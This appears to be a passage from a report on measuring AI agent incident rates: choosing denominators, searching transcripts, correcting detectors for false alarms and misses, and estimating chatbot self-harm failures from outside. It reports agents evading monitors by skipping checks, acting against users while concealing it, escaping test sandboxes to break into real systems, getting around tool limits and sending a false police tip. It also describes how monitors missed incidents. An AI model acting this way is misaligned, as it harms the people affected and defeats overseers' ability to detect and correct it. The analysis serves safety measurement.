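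The unit affects comparisons in real data too. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which an agent departed from a developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. Agents inside a code editor had 0.132 episodes per user turn, 2.6 times the rate of 0.051 for agents that developers ran from a command line. The difference is smaller per session because command-line sessions have more turns. The published shares imply about 0.85 episodes per session for editor agents and 0.68 for command-line agents, a ratio of 1.25.

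Counting only damage that was hard to reverse may switch the order of editor and command-line sessions. The same data imply about five such cases in 12,231 editor sessions and six in 8,343 command-line sessions, too few to show a real difference in either direction.

A company can avoid most of these disputes by publishing its incident count with total sessions, tool calls and agent-hours. Readers could then calculate every rate in the table and see whether an apparent improvement came from fewer incidents or from a larger denominator. If the company publishes only one rate, the rate per session is the best of the three because speed and subagents affect it least. The company should also publish the average session length, because it has grown so fast.

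### Counting only opportunities

An opportunity-based rate divides incidents by the number of situations in which the harm was possible. Examples include the number of road closures a robotaxi enters per thousand it encounters, and the number of incidents per irreversible tool call. A coding agent mostly reads files and edits ones it can restore, so a rate per tool call can look reassuringly low mainly because it counts these harmless steps. An operator cannot lower an opportunity-based rate by adding harmless steps.

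*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research organization Transluce, illustrates the difference. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of sessions, but many sessions had no check to evade. If only a quarter had one (an invented share), severe cases would have occurred in 7.6% of the sessions where evasion was possible. A firm that requires review of every change should plan with the higher figure.

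One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules. Without that user, the rate would be roughly 1% per session, provided the user supplied only a small part of the sessions. The session rate doesn't include the number of opportunities to break a rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the agents behaved worse for this user or had more rules to break.

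One objection to opportunity-based units is that opportunities are hard to recognize. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but a log may not show whether there was one. Reading a patient's records changes nothing in the database, yet it can be a serious breach of privacy. An agent can also create an opportunity nobody planned for, such as by finding a password in an old file. Analysts will miss these unplanned opportunities if they list the dangerous situations in advance, but if they wait until they have read the incidents, they will tend to include only situations that went wrong.

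Opportunity-based rates also give no credit for removing the danger. Suppose an operator takes away the agent's permission to delete data in 90% of sessions, and wrongful deletions fall by 90%. The rate per opportunity stays exactly the same. The two kinds of rate fit together as follows:

**incidents per session = opportunities per session × incidents per opportunity**

In the worked example, each session had an average of 0.32 irreversible actions, and there were 62.5 incidents per million of these actions. Multiplying the two gives the 20 incidents per million sessions. Restricting access lowers the number of opportunities per session, while better judgement by the model lowers the number of incidents per opportunity. A company should therefore publish the incident rate per opportunity alongside the rate per session, because the rate per opportunity alone can hide a large reduction in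 harm, or a large increase if agents gain access to more systems.

### Supervised and unsupervised hours

Incidents in supervised hours reflect how the agent and the person perform together, as with Tesla's driver assistance. Among the episodes whose resolution Tang and colleagues could observe, 91% required the developer to object, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. The study probably understates self-correction because it identified episodes through developers' objections, but it still gives little reason to expect that an agent would do as well without supervision.

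A change in the mix of supervised and unsupervised hours can also produce a false trend, as a change in the mix of roads does for cars. Suppose agents cause 50 incidents per million supervised agent-hours and 500 per million unsupervised ones. If the unsupervised share rises from 20% to 40%, the combined rate rises from 140 to 230, even though neither separate rate has changed. If both rates then fall by a quarter, the product is safer, but the combined rate is still 23% higher than at the start.

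The share of supervised work varies with user experience and task complexity. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Supervised work is therefore an easier mix of tasks, so an analyst should compare supervised and unsupervised incident rates within the same type of task.

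It is hard to tell which hours were supervised, because a log can show whether a person approved an action but not whether anyone was looking at the screen. Experienced users approved fewer actions than new users but interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so at least some were still watching. Anthropic found human involvement in 73% of API tool calls, which it treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. At a minimum, a company should separate actions that a person approved, actions during which a person was present and could interrupt, and actions with nobody present. It should also record dangerous actions that a person blocked, since these near misses are the best available evidence of what would happen without supervision.

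Outsiders know least about the hours when agents run unattended. Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions and leaves out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. The figures of four turns per session and 10 actions per turn come only from work with a person taking part.

### Two catalogues that cannot give a rate

Careful collections of agent incidents already exist, but dividing their totals by some measure of use could mislead. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this. The agent did both in 25 cases.

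The total depends on how METR found the cases. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two cases anonymously. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it discloses. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

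METR also observes that no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is weaker evidence about agents in general than about these cases, because an agent that had erased its logs would have been less likely to end up on the list.

*The Agent Incident Registry* is larger and has a broader scope. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports, merged duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They separate harm that happened to someone from harm that a researcher only showed to be possible. A coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 belongs to the first group. An email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data belongs to the second, because nobody documented a real victim. Only 184 of the 487 records involve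 actual harm.

Kumar and colleagues state that the registry has no usage figures and cannot support a failure rate. Readers could easily mistake one of their results for such a rate. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that act on request. This difference mostly reflects who reported the cases, so it does not show that autonomy makes agents almost seven times as dangerous. Researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness supplied 92% of the assistant records but 44% of the records about fully autonomous systems, and their records almost never involve a victim.

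The registry also counts a whole attack campaign as one record, however many victims it had. Its creators disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. Neither point makes the records less useful to someone designing a safety test, who needs to know what can go wrong more than how often it does.

### Published rates from real use

A few studies do have both a count and a denominator. Most of them cover coding agents, whose work leaves unusually complete logs.

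| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Departures from a developer's wishes that drew an objection | 783 per 1,000 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.5 per 1,000 sessions |
| Transluce | Severe monitor evasion | 19 per 1,000 sessions |
| Baumann and colleagues | Security flaws in code written almost entirely by agents | 0.47 per 1,000 lines |

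The first two rows come from the same sessions and differ by a factor of about 1,500, so the definition of an incident matters far more here than the choice among reasonable units. The figure for lasting damage is based on 11 cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.0 per 1,000 sessions. It excludes harm that the developer never noticed or never mentioned to the agent. The studies overlap because they all use sessions from the SWE-chat collection. The developers in that collection are early adopters who chose to publish their logs.

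OpenAI has released figures on its staff's use of coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal runs over five months. Its system raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or at most one per 10,000 runs, and none at the highest level of severity. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate for ordinary work is lower. However, these are alert rates, and the incident rate depends on how many incidents the monitor missed.

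Only the figure for security flaws has a human comparison. Code written by people had 0.12 flaws per 1,000 lines, about a quarter of the rate for agent-written code. Baumann and colleagues counted flaws with an automated scanner, and a flaw in code may never harm anyone. The number of lines is also a doubtful measure of exposure. The overall rate was 0.13, so close to the human rate that agents can have written no more than about 6% of the lines, even though they wrote nearly all the code in 41% of sessions. The human changes must therefore have been much larger on average. If some consisted of copied or automatically generated files, those lines would lower the human rate even if people wrote code no more safely than agents.

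Nobody appears to have published an incident rate per agent-hour or per completed task from real use. Anthropic and other companies that run their own coding agents could calculate the hourly rate from logs they already keep. A rate per task would take more work, because they would first have to agree on what counts as one task.

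## Finding agent incidents in logs

An agent's incident rate can be measured per session, tool call or agent-hour. The incidents are usually counted by searching transcripts, the stored records of an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions in one run. People harmed by an agent may not notice. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, the public would probably still not know about any of these incidents.

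A log-based count includes an incident only if the company kept and searched the transcript, its detector flagged the transcript, and a reviewer agreed.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left some test machines connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day.

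To search that fast, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts because a person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

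| Search | Transcripts | Severe incidents | Runs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 3 | 6 |
| August | The overlooked batch | 1 more | 1 more |
| Wider search, reported in September | About 481 million | The same 4 | The same 7 |

Anthropic knew of all four incidents before its wider search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits that search with finding them. The search added evidence that cases this severe were rare elsewhere in Anthropic's records.

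### One in 47,000 or one in 120 million

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower. The count rose by one while the denominator grew 3,400-fold. However, 98% of the transcripts in the larger pool showed no sign of internet access. Dividing by only the 9.2 million that did gives a rate of one in 2.3 million.

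The figure of one in 47,000 may not even describe Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because the fourth incident came from outside the 141,006 runs. US Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs covered.

Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. The models in these tests were told to attack something, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Few customers' sessions combine those conditions, so break-ins of this kind are probably much rarer there than one in 47,000. Many transcripts in the larger pool lower its rate because the model had no route to a real system, whereas customers routinely connect agents to real files and accounts. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be above or below one in 120 million.

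Incident rates depend heavily on the setting, as another set of tests shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the same safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21% of runs, about 5,000 times the share in Anthropic's July search. The two searches may not have used the same severity threshold, but no plausible difference in definition would explain so large a gap. Anthropic's total of four excludes these runs because the institute conducted the tests.

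Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situations in which its models had misbehaved. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These are rates per opportunity, and they are probably inflated because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behavior. Converting them to a rate per session would require knowing how often such situations arise in real use, which Anthropic says it does not know.

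Even the number of severe incidents depends on how Anthropic grouped the runs. It counted seven runs as four incidents, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. Counting runs instead raises the rate in the larger pool from one in 120 million to one in 69 million. The same outside partner built the tests behind all seven runs, so they are closer to one shared failure than to seven independent ones. A Poisson interval around either rate would therefore be too narrow.

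### Lowering the severity threshold

The count of four covers only severe cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less severe ones. Models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

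The four Claude workarounds came to light because Anthropic lowered the severity threshold for its search. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company had first searched for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and found no more. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of lesser incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. If there were 40 lesser incidents (an invented figure), the total would be 44 instead of four, with no change in how the models had behaved.

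It can be hard to decide what counts as an incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model that was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The tip arguably doesn't qualify if an incident requires breaking an explicit instruction, but it clearly does if giving false information to a real police department is enough. The department marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it, so a definition based on actual harm might exclude it.

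The count also depends on the date of the search. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. The January break-in was discovered after about seven months. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic started looking, even though the first incident happened in winter. Analysts should chart incidents by the date they happened and treat recent months as incomplete. In October, Anthropic was still searching a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and its internal use of Claude.

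### Correcting for false alarms

No detector is perfect. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. Together they determine how many transcripts it flags:

**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate**

Solving for the true share gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for medical screening tests:

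**true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

For example, Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. The classifier flagged 2.5% of episodes late in the training of Claude Mythos 5.1. If it had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% (both invented), the true share would be (2.5% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 1.9%. If the false-positive rate were 2% instead, the estimate would fall by about two-thirds, to 0.6%.

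This problem is much worse when incidents are rare. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains a real incident, and a company searches 10 million transcripts. The first detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. A second, more careful AI review then keeps 90% of the true cases it receives and 0.5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | True cases left | Harmless transcripts left | Share that are true |
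|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| After the second review | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The first detector raises more than 1,100 false flags for each true one, even though it sounds accurate. Reporting its flags as incidents would overstate the incident rate a thousandfold.

In practice, the formula can't correct for that first stage's false positives, because nobody measures the false-positive rate precisely enough. If the analyst knows that the rate is exactly 1%, the formula gives the right answer, one in 100,000. An analyst who believes it is 0.99% will get 12 in 100,000, and one who believes it is 1.01% will get a negative number.

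For rare incidents, it is better to have people read the 581 transcripts that pass the second review. Careful reading would leave the 81 true cases. Dividing 81 by the combined sensitivity of the two stages (0.9 × 0.9, or 81%) then recovers the original 100. The same division corrects police records for unreported crashes. It assumes that the two stages miss cases independently, but the second may well tend to miss the same kinds of cases as the first.

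People also make mistakes when they review flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers of incident flags could easily do the same, particularly if they have come to expect false alarms after seeing hundreds in a row.

Long runs are also prone to false alarms when a detector judges each action separately. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a run of 1,000 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Some of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents had well over 1,000 actions. The company therefore has to decide how many actions must be flagged before the whole run is flagged. Requiring more will reduce false alarms but miss incidents in which only a few actions look bad.

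### Estimating what a search missed

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of known incidents, and severe ones are scarce. Anthropic tested several of its monitoring systems on the three incidents from July. Its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught two of them but would likely have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate system that blocks risky actions in Claude Code would have stopped the Mythos 5 incident and one of the others, but mostly failed on the third.

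The offline monitor caught two of the three incidents, a sensitivity of 67% with a 95% interval from 9% to 99%. It missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying of the three. A company that relied on this monitor could therefore have published a count that was only one too low but excluded that incident.

A third set of detectors, which block hacking in released products, would have caught all three incidents. But these detectors respond to the test instructions, before the model has done anything wrong. They would also flag harmless hacking tests, so the number of flags is a poor measure of the number of incidents.

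The wider search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but four successes out of four are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the rest, since earlier searches had already found them. Claude could review only the transcripts that the first pass flagged, so it would not have read about an incident that left no visible sign of internet access.

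Reviewers can estimate misses more directly by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 20,000 of 1 million transcripts, and reviewers confirm 5,000 incidents among them. They then read 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged transcripts and find four more. Each transcript in the sample represents 490 unflagged transcripts, so the estimate is 1,960 missed incidents. This gives an estimated total of 6,960 incidents and a detector sensitivity of 72%. Because the estimate of misses is based on only four cases, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

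Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts works for common, minor incidents but not for rare, severe ones. Anthropic's wider search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be one missed incident per 1,000 transcripts, or 472,000 in all. Lowering that limit to four missed incidents would require reading about 354 million transcripts and finding no incidents.

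Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading mainly where incidents are most likely, such as hacking tests with internet access. If they read a sample of 3,000 from a pool of 141,006 and found no missed incidents, the upper limit on misses in that pool would be about 140. That is far more than the three incidents Anthropic found there, but much lower than 472,000.

A company can also hide invented incidents among ordinary transcripts and count how many its detector catches. If the detector catches 45 of 50, its estimated sensitivity to incidents of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. But staff can plant only the kinds of incident they have thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had never covered the combination of conditions behind its real incidents, so planted incidents might have missed it too.

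### Use that nobody monitored

Even a sensitive detector misses incidents in traffic it doesn't check. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's detectors for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and the recording of flags.

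For that period, the monitoring records would have contained no incidents from these platforms, however the contractors behaved. Including unmonitored exchanges in the denominator makes a product look safer. Suppose a company confirms 1,000 harmful exchanges among the 1 billion it monitored, a rate of 1 per million. If it adds 133 million unmonitored exchanges to the total, the rate falls to 0.88 per million.

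The company should leave the unmonitored exchanges out of the rate and publish their number separately, rather than assume they were as safe as the rest. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common among them, the overall rate would be 2.1 per million, more than twice the published figure. Harmful exchanges could be more or less common among contractors than among customers. Many contractors were trying to provoke bad answers as part of their job, and The Next Web reports that outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted them.

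Anthropic could partly fill this gap because it still had the transcripts. It later had a Claude model check everything the contractors had written, and the model raised 1,197 high-risk flags. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

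That is good evidence about the 62. The 378 could still include about 35 concerning cases, even though the sample of 30 contained none. Staff read only flagged transcripts, 92 in all, so their reading can't be used to estimate what the later scan missed. Dividing the 1,197 transcripts by the 133 million exchanges doesn't give a rate, because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

Searching a known random share of transcripts is much less of a problem, because the analyst can scale up the result. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. If a company reviews a random 5% and finds two incidents, the best estimate is 40 in total, with an interval from about 5 to 144. But a small sample can easily miss rare incidents. If a company has seven incident runs in its records and reviews a random 5% of them all, it has a 70% chance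 of seeing none of the seven.

The Next Web notes that legal duties to report AI incidents begin only once a company knows about them, just as carmakers don't have to report crashes they never hear of. A regulator would therefore need to know how much usage each developer had searched for incidents, as well as how many it had found.

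## Estimating rates from outside the company

A company that holds the transcripts can search them for incidents and divide the count by its total usage. Outsiders usually have neither the transcripts nor the usage total, so they estimate the rate from news reports, surveys, web traffic and figures that companies have announced. Because these estimates are poor measures of the absolute level of harm, most of the methods are designed to detect whether harm per use is rising or falling.

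Mengesha and colleagues start with a monitoring question that specifies a subject at risk, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" Filling in the blanks defines the numerator and denominator before anyone looks at the data.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 evidence is a direct reading from an authoritative source, such as federal crash filings. Tier 2 is a combination of several partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains, which is tier 4. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.

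The two trends together give a category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain to call, the question is unclassifiable. "Mitigating" does not mean that total harm has fallen.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case is an estimate of how many conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved a US user seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

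Incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries, one on chatbot personas designed to promote harm and the other on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's disclosure therefore appears in the data as a sharp increase in harm. The OECD's monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

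They therefore built a tier 2 estimate. The next table shows it for one week at the start of the two years and one week at the end. The last three rows are calculated from their assumptions.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | about 75% | just over 60% |
| Share of users in the US | 18% | 18% |
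| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share with a poor response | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with a poor response | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The assumed share of poor responses is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. Exposure totals about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Harm, meaning conversations with a poor response, totals 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by about 45%. The classifier assigns a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

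Annual totals do not show the changes within 2025. If user numbers grew linearly, poor responses peaked at about 150,000 a week in July, dropped to about 54,000 in August and ended the year slightly below their January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and reversal within one period.

### Where the improvement comes from

The harm estimate is not a separate count of bad outcomes:

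**harm = exposure × share of poor responses**

Harm per conversation is harm divided by exposure, so the exposure cancels and leaves the average share of poor responses. That share is the assumed 60% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, which is the average of 60%, 20% and 8% weighted by each month's traffic. User numbers affect the 2025 figure only through those weights, which lower it from the 40% that equal monthly traffic would have given. The rest of the fall from 60% comes from OpenAI's test results.

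The 0.15% share also cancels out. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the trend would stay the same. If the share changed between the years, only the exposure trend would be affected. For exposure to have stayed flat, the 2024 share would have to have been about 0.45%. That seems unlikely, so the growth in exposure is the more reliable half of the result.

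The estimate of 243 million weekly US chatbot users is uncertain. It is almost as high as the total number of US adults who use the internet, which is 249 million according to the same paper's appendix. Some chatbot users are teenagers, but the estimate probably also counts many people twice because they use both ChatGPT and a rival.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

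The 0.15% figure doesn't measure exactly what the monitoring question covers. It may be too low, because someone can seek support over self-harm or passing suicidal thoughts without showing explicit signs of a plan. It counts people rather than conversations, and one person may have several such conversations in a week. It also covers users worldwide, with no separate figure for the United States. False alarms, which OpenAI says its detector has to tolerate, raise the figure. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of all other users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

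The figure is also a single estimate, which OpenAI called initial and said might "change materially". DT Next's opinion article *Moral hazard* criticized the company for omitting historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. OpenAI may have had none to publish. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

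The shares of poor responses are a bigger problem because they come from test conversations that OpenAI chose as especially likely to draw a bad answer. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic, so multiplying them by millions of ordinary conversations probably overstates the harm. The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, but OpenAI's own measures of one improvement differ. The table compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5.

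| Measure | Poor responses, August version | Poor responses, October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate for real traffic | – | – | 65% |
| Automated test on over 1,000 hard self-harm conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent, scored in October | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm intent, scored in November | 10.7% | 10.7% | none |
| Self-harm instructions, scored in October | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
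| Self-harm instructions, scored in November | 14.2% | 5.7% | 60% |

The two October scores are from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which counts only answers that break the company's content rules. In November OpenAI published new scores for both versions, along with scores for GPT-5.1, and these no longer showed the improvement on self-harm intent. The most likely reason is a change in the test questions or the automated grader.

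The 65% is the most relevant of these figures because it concerns real conversations, and it fits the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. The evidence is thinner for the largest drop in the model, from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues note that they had to interpret charts and relative figures. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the model's overall drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%.

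### How much the verdict depends on one assumption

The classifier treats every input as uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues chose an uncertainty factor of two for harm, so an estimate of 2.4 million has a 95% range of 1.2 to 4.8 million, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. The classifier then draws many sets of possible values and classifies each one. By their formula, about 82% of the draws are mitigating and 14% escalating. The method treats only the difference between these two shares, about 69 percentage points, as classifiable and divides it in the same proportions, which gives roughly 59% mitigating and 10% escalating.

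The next table applies this formula to two other sets of assumptions, with exposure and the uncertainty factors unchanged.

| Assumption | Poor responses in 2024 | Poor responses in 2025 | Weight on "mitigating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60% | 33% | 59% |
| Other companies' chatbots stay at 60% | 60% | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-4o's share follows from the clinicians' 52% | 17% | 14% | 13% |

The second row assumes that rivals handled a third of the conversations from August 2025 and did not improve. Mengesha and colleagues name the reliance on ChatGPT's data as a limitation, and OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. A later test suggests that companies differ. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated users in crisis and found high-intensity harm rates of 8% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5.

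The third row keeps the October version's 8%, so GPT-4o's share must have been about 17% for the update to be 52% better. This puts GPT-4o slightly ahead of the August version of GPT-5, which may be an artifact of combining two tests. Even so, replacing one test result with another from the same announcement raises the weight on "unclassifiable" to 78%.

The classifier makes the published result look weaker than it should because it draws harm and exposure independently, although an error in the user numbers would affect both equally and cancel out. Removing that error would raise the 59% to about 68%, provided the factor of two is enough to cover the poor-response shares. The clinicians' comparison suggests that it isn't, since 17% is less than a third of 60%.

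Chatbots probably responded better to suicidal users at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, since nearly all of OpenAI's measures suggest an improvement. The evidence does not support a figure of 45% for the year or an estimate of 4 million failures.

### Chat logs and complaints

Researchers can check a chatbot's behavior independently of the developer's tests by studying conversations that users share with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which participants expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

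The failure rate was therefore about 44% under the monitoring question's definition, which includes failing to discourage. This is closer to the assumed 60% than OpenAI's warning about its tests might suggest, but the study looked at people caught up in delusional exchanges, who are not typical users. Counting only active encouragement would lower the rate to about 11%, so an estimate of this kind should give both figures.

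In a proposal published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, McBain and colleagues call for future monitoring to separate crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and general emotional use, according to epocrates' summary. This would make it easier to compare a company's 0.15% with a rival's figure for the same kind of conversation.

User complaints are another source of data from outside the company. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI product and an administrator looks for patterns, much as US health agencies do with vaccine side effects. Its example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

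Complaints can reveal a sudden change like this quickly, but they overrepresent problems that make a striking post. Dai and colleagues also describe an analysis of Reddit posts in which talk of using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They say such posts cannot show how common this use is without the company's own data. The self-harm estimate has another weakness, because it applies GPT-4o's failure rate to the four months before GPT-4o was released.

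### Incident monitoring as disease surveillance

Health agencies also work with late and incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many classified an outbreak by phase when they could not measure it precisely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to AI, using six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a persistently high level without effective controls, a persistent level with controls, and rare and controlled occurrence.

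The method adjusts the incident count in three steps before assigning a phase.

The paper first corrects for reporting delay. The 75 automated-vehicle incidents it took from the AI Incident Database appeared there 170 days late on average, so recent months always look too safe. If past delays suggest that the database has received 40% of a month's incidents so far, four recorded incidents become an estimated ten. The correction is too large if reporting has become faster.

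Next it divides by exposure. For automated vehicles, the denominator is the mileage companies reported to California. Deepfakes have no such record, so Abraham and colleagues count the stars that programmers have given to eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halve the value of each star every two years. Stars show interest among programmers, but a criminal group can make thousands of fake videos without adding a star, or use a commercial product that isn't on GitHub. The rate of decay is also a guess. If stars lost half their value every year, those from two years ago would count half as much as they do now, and a rate based on them would double.

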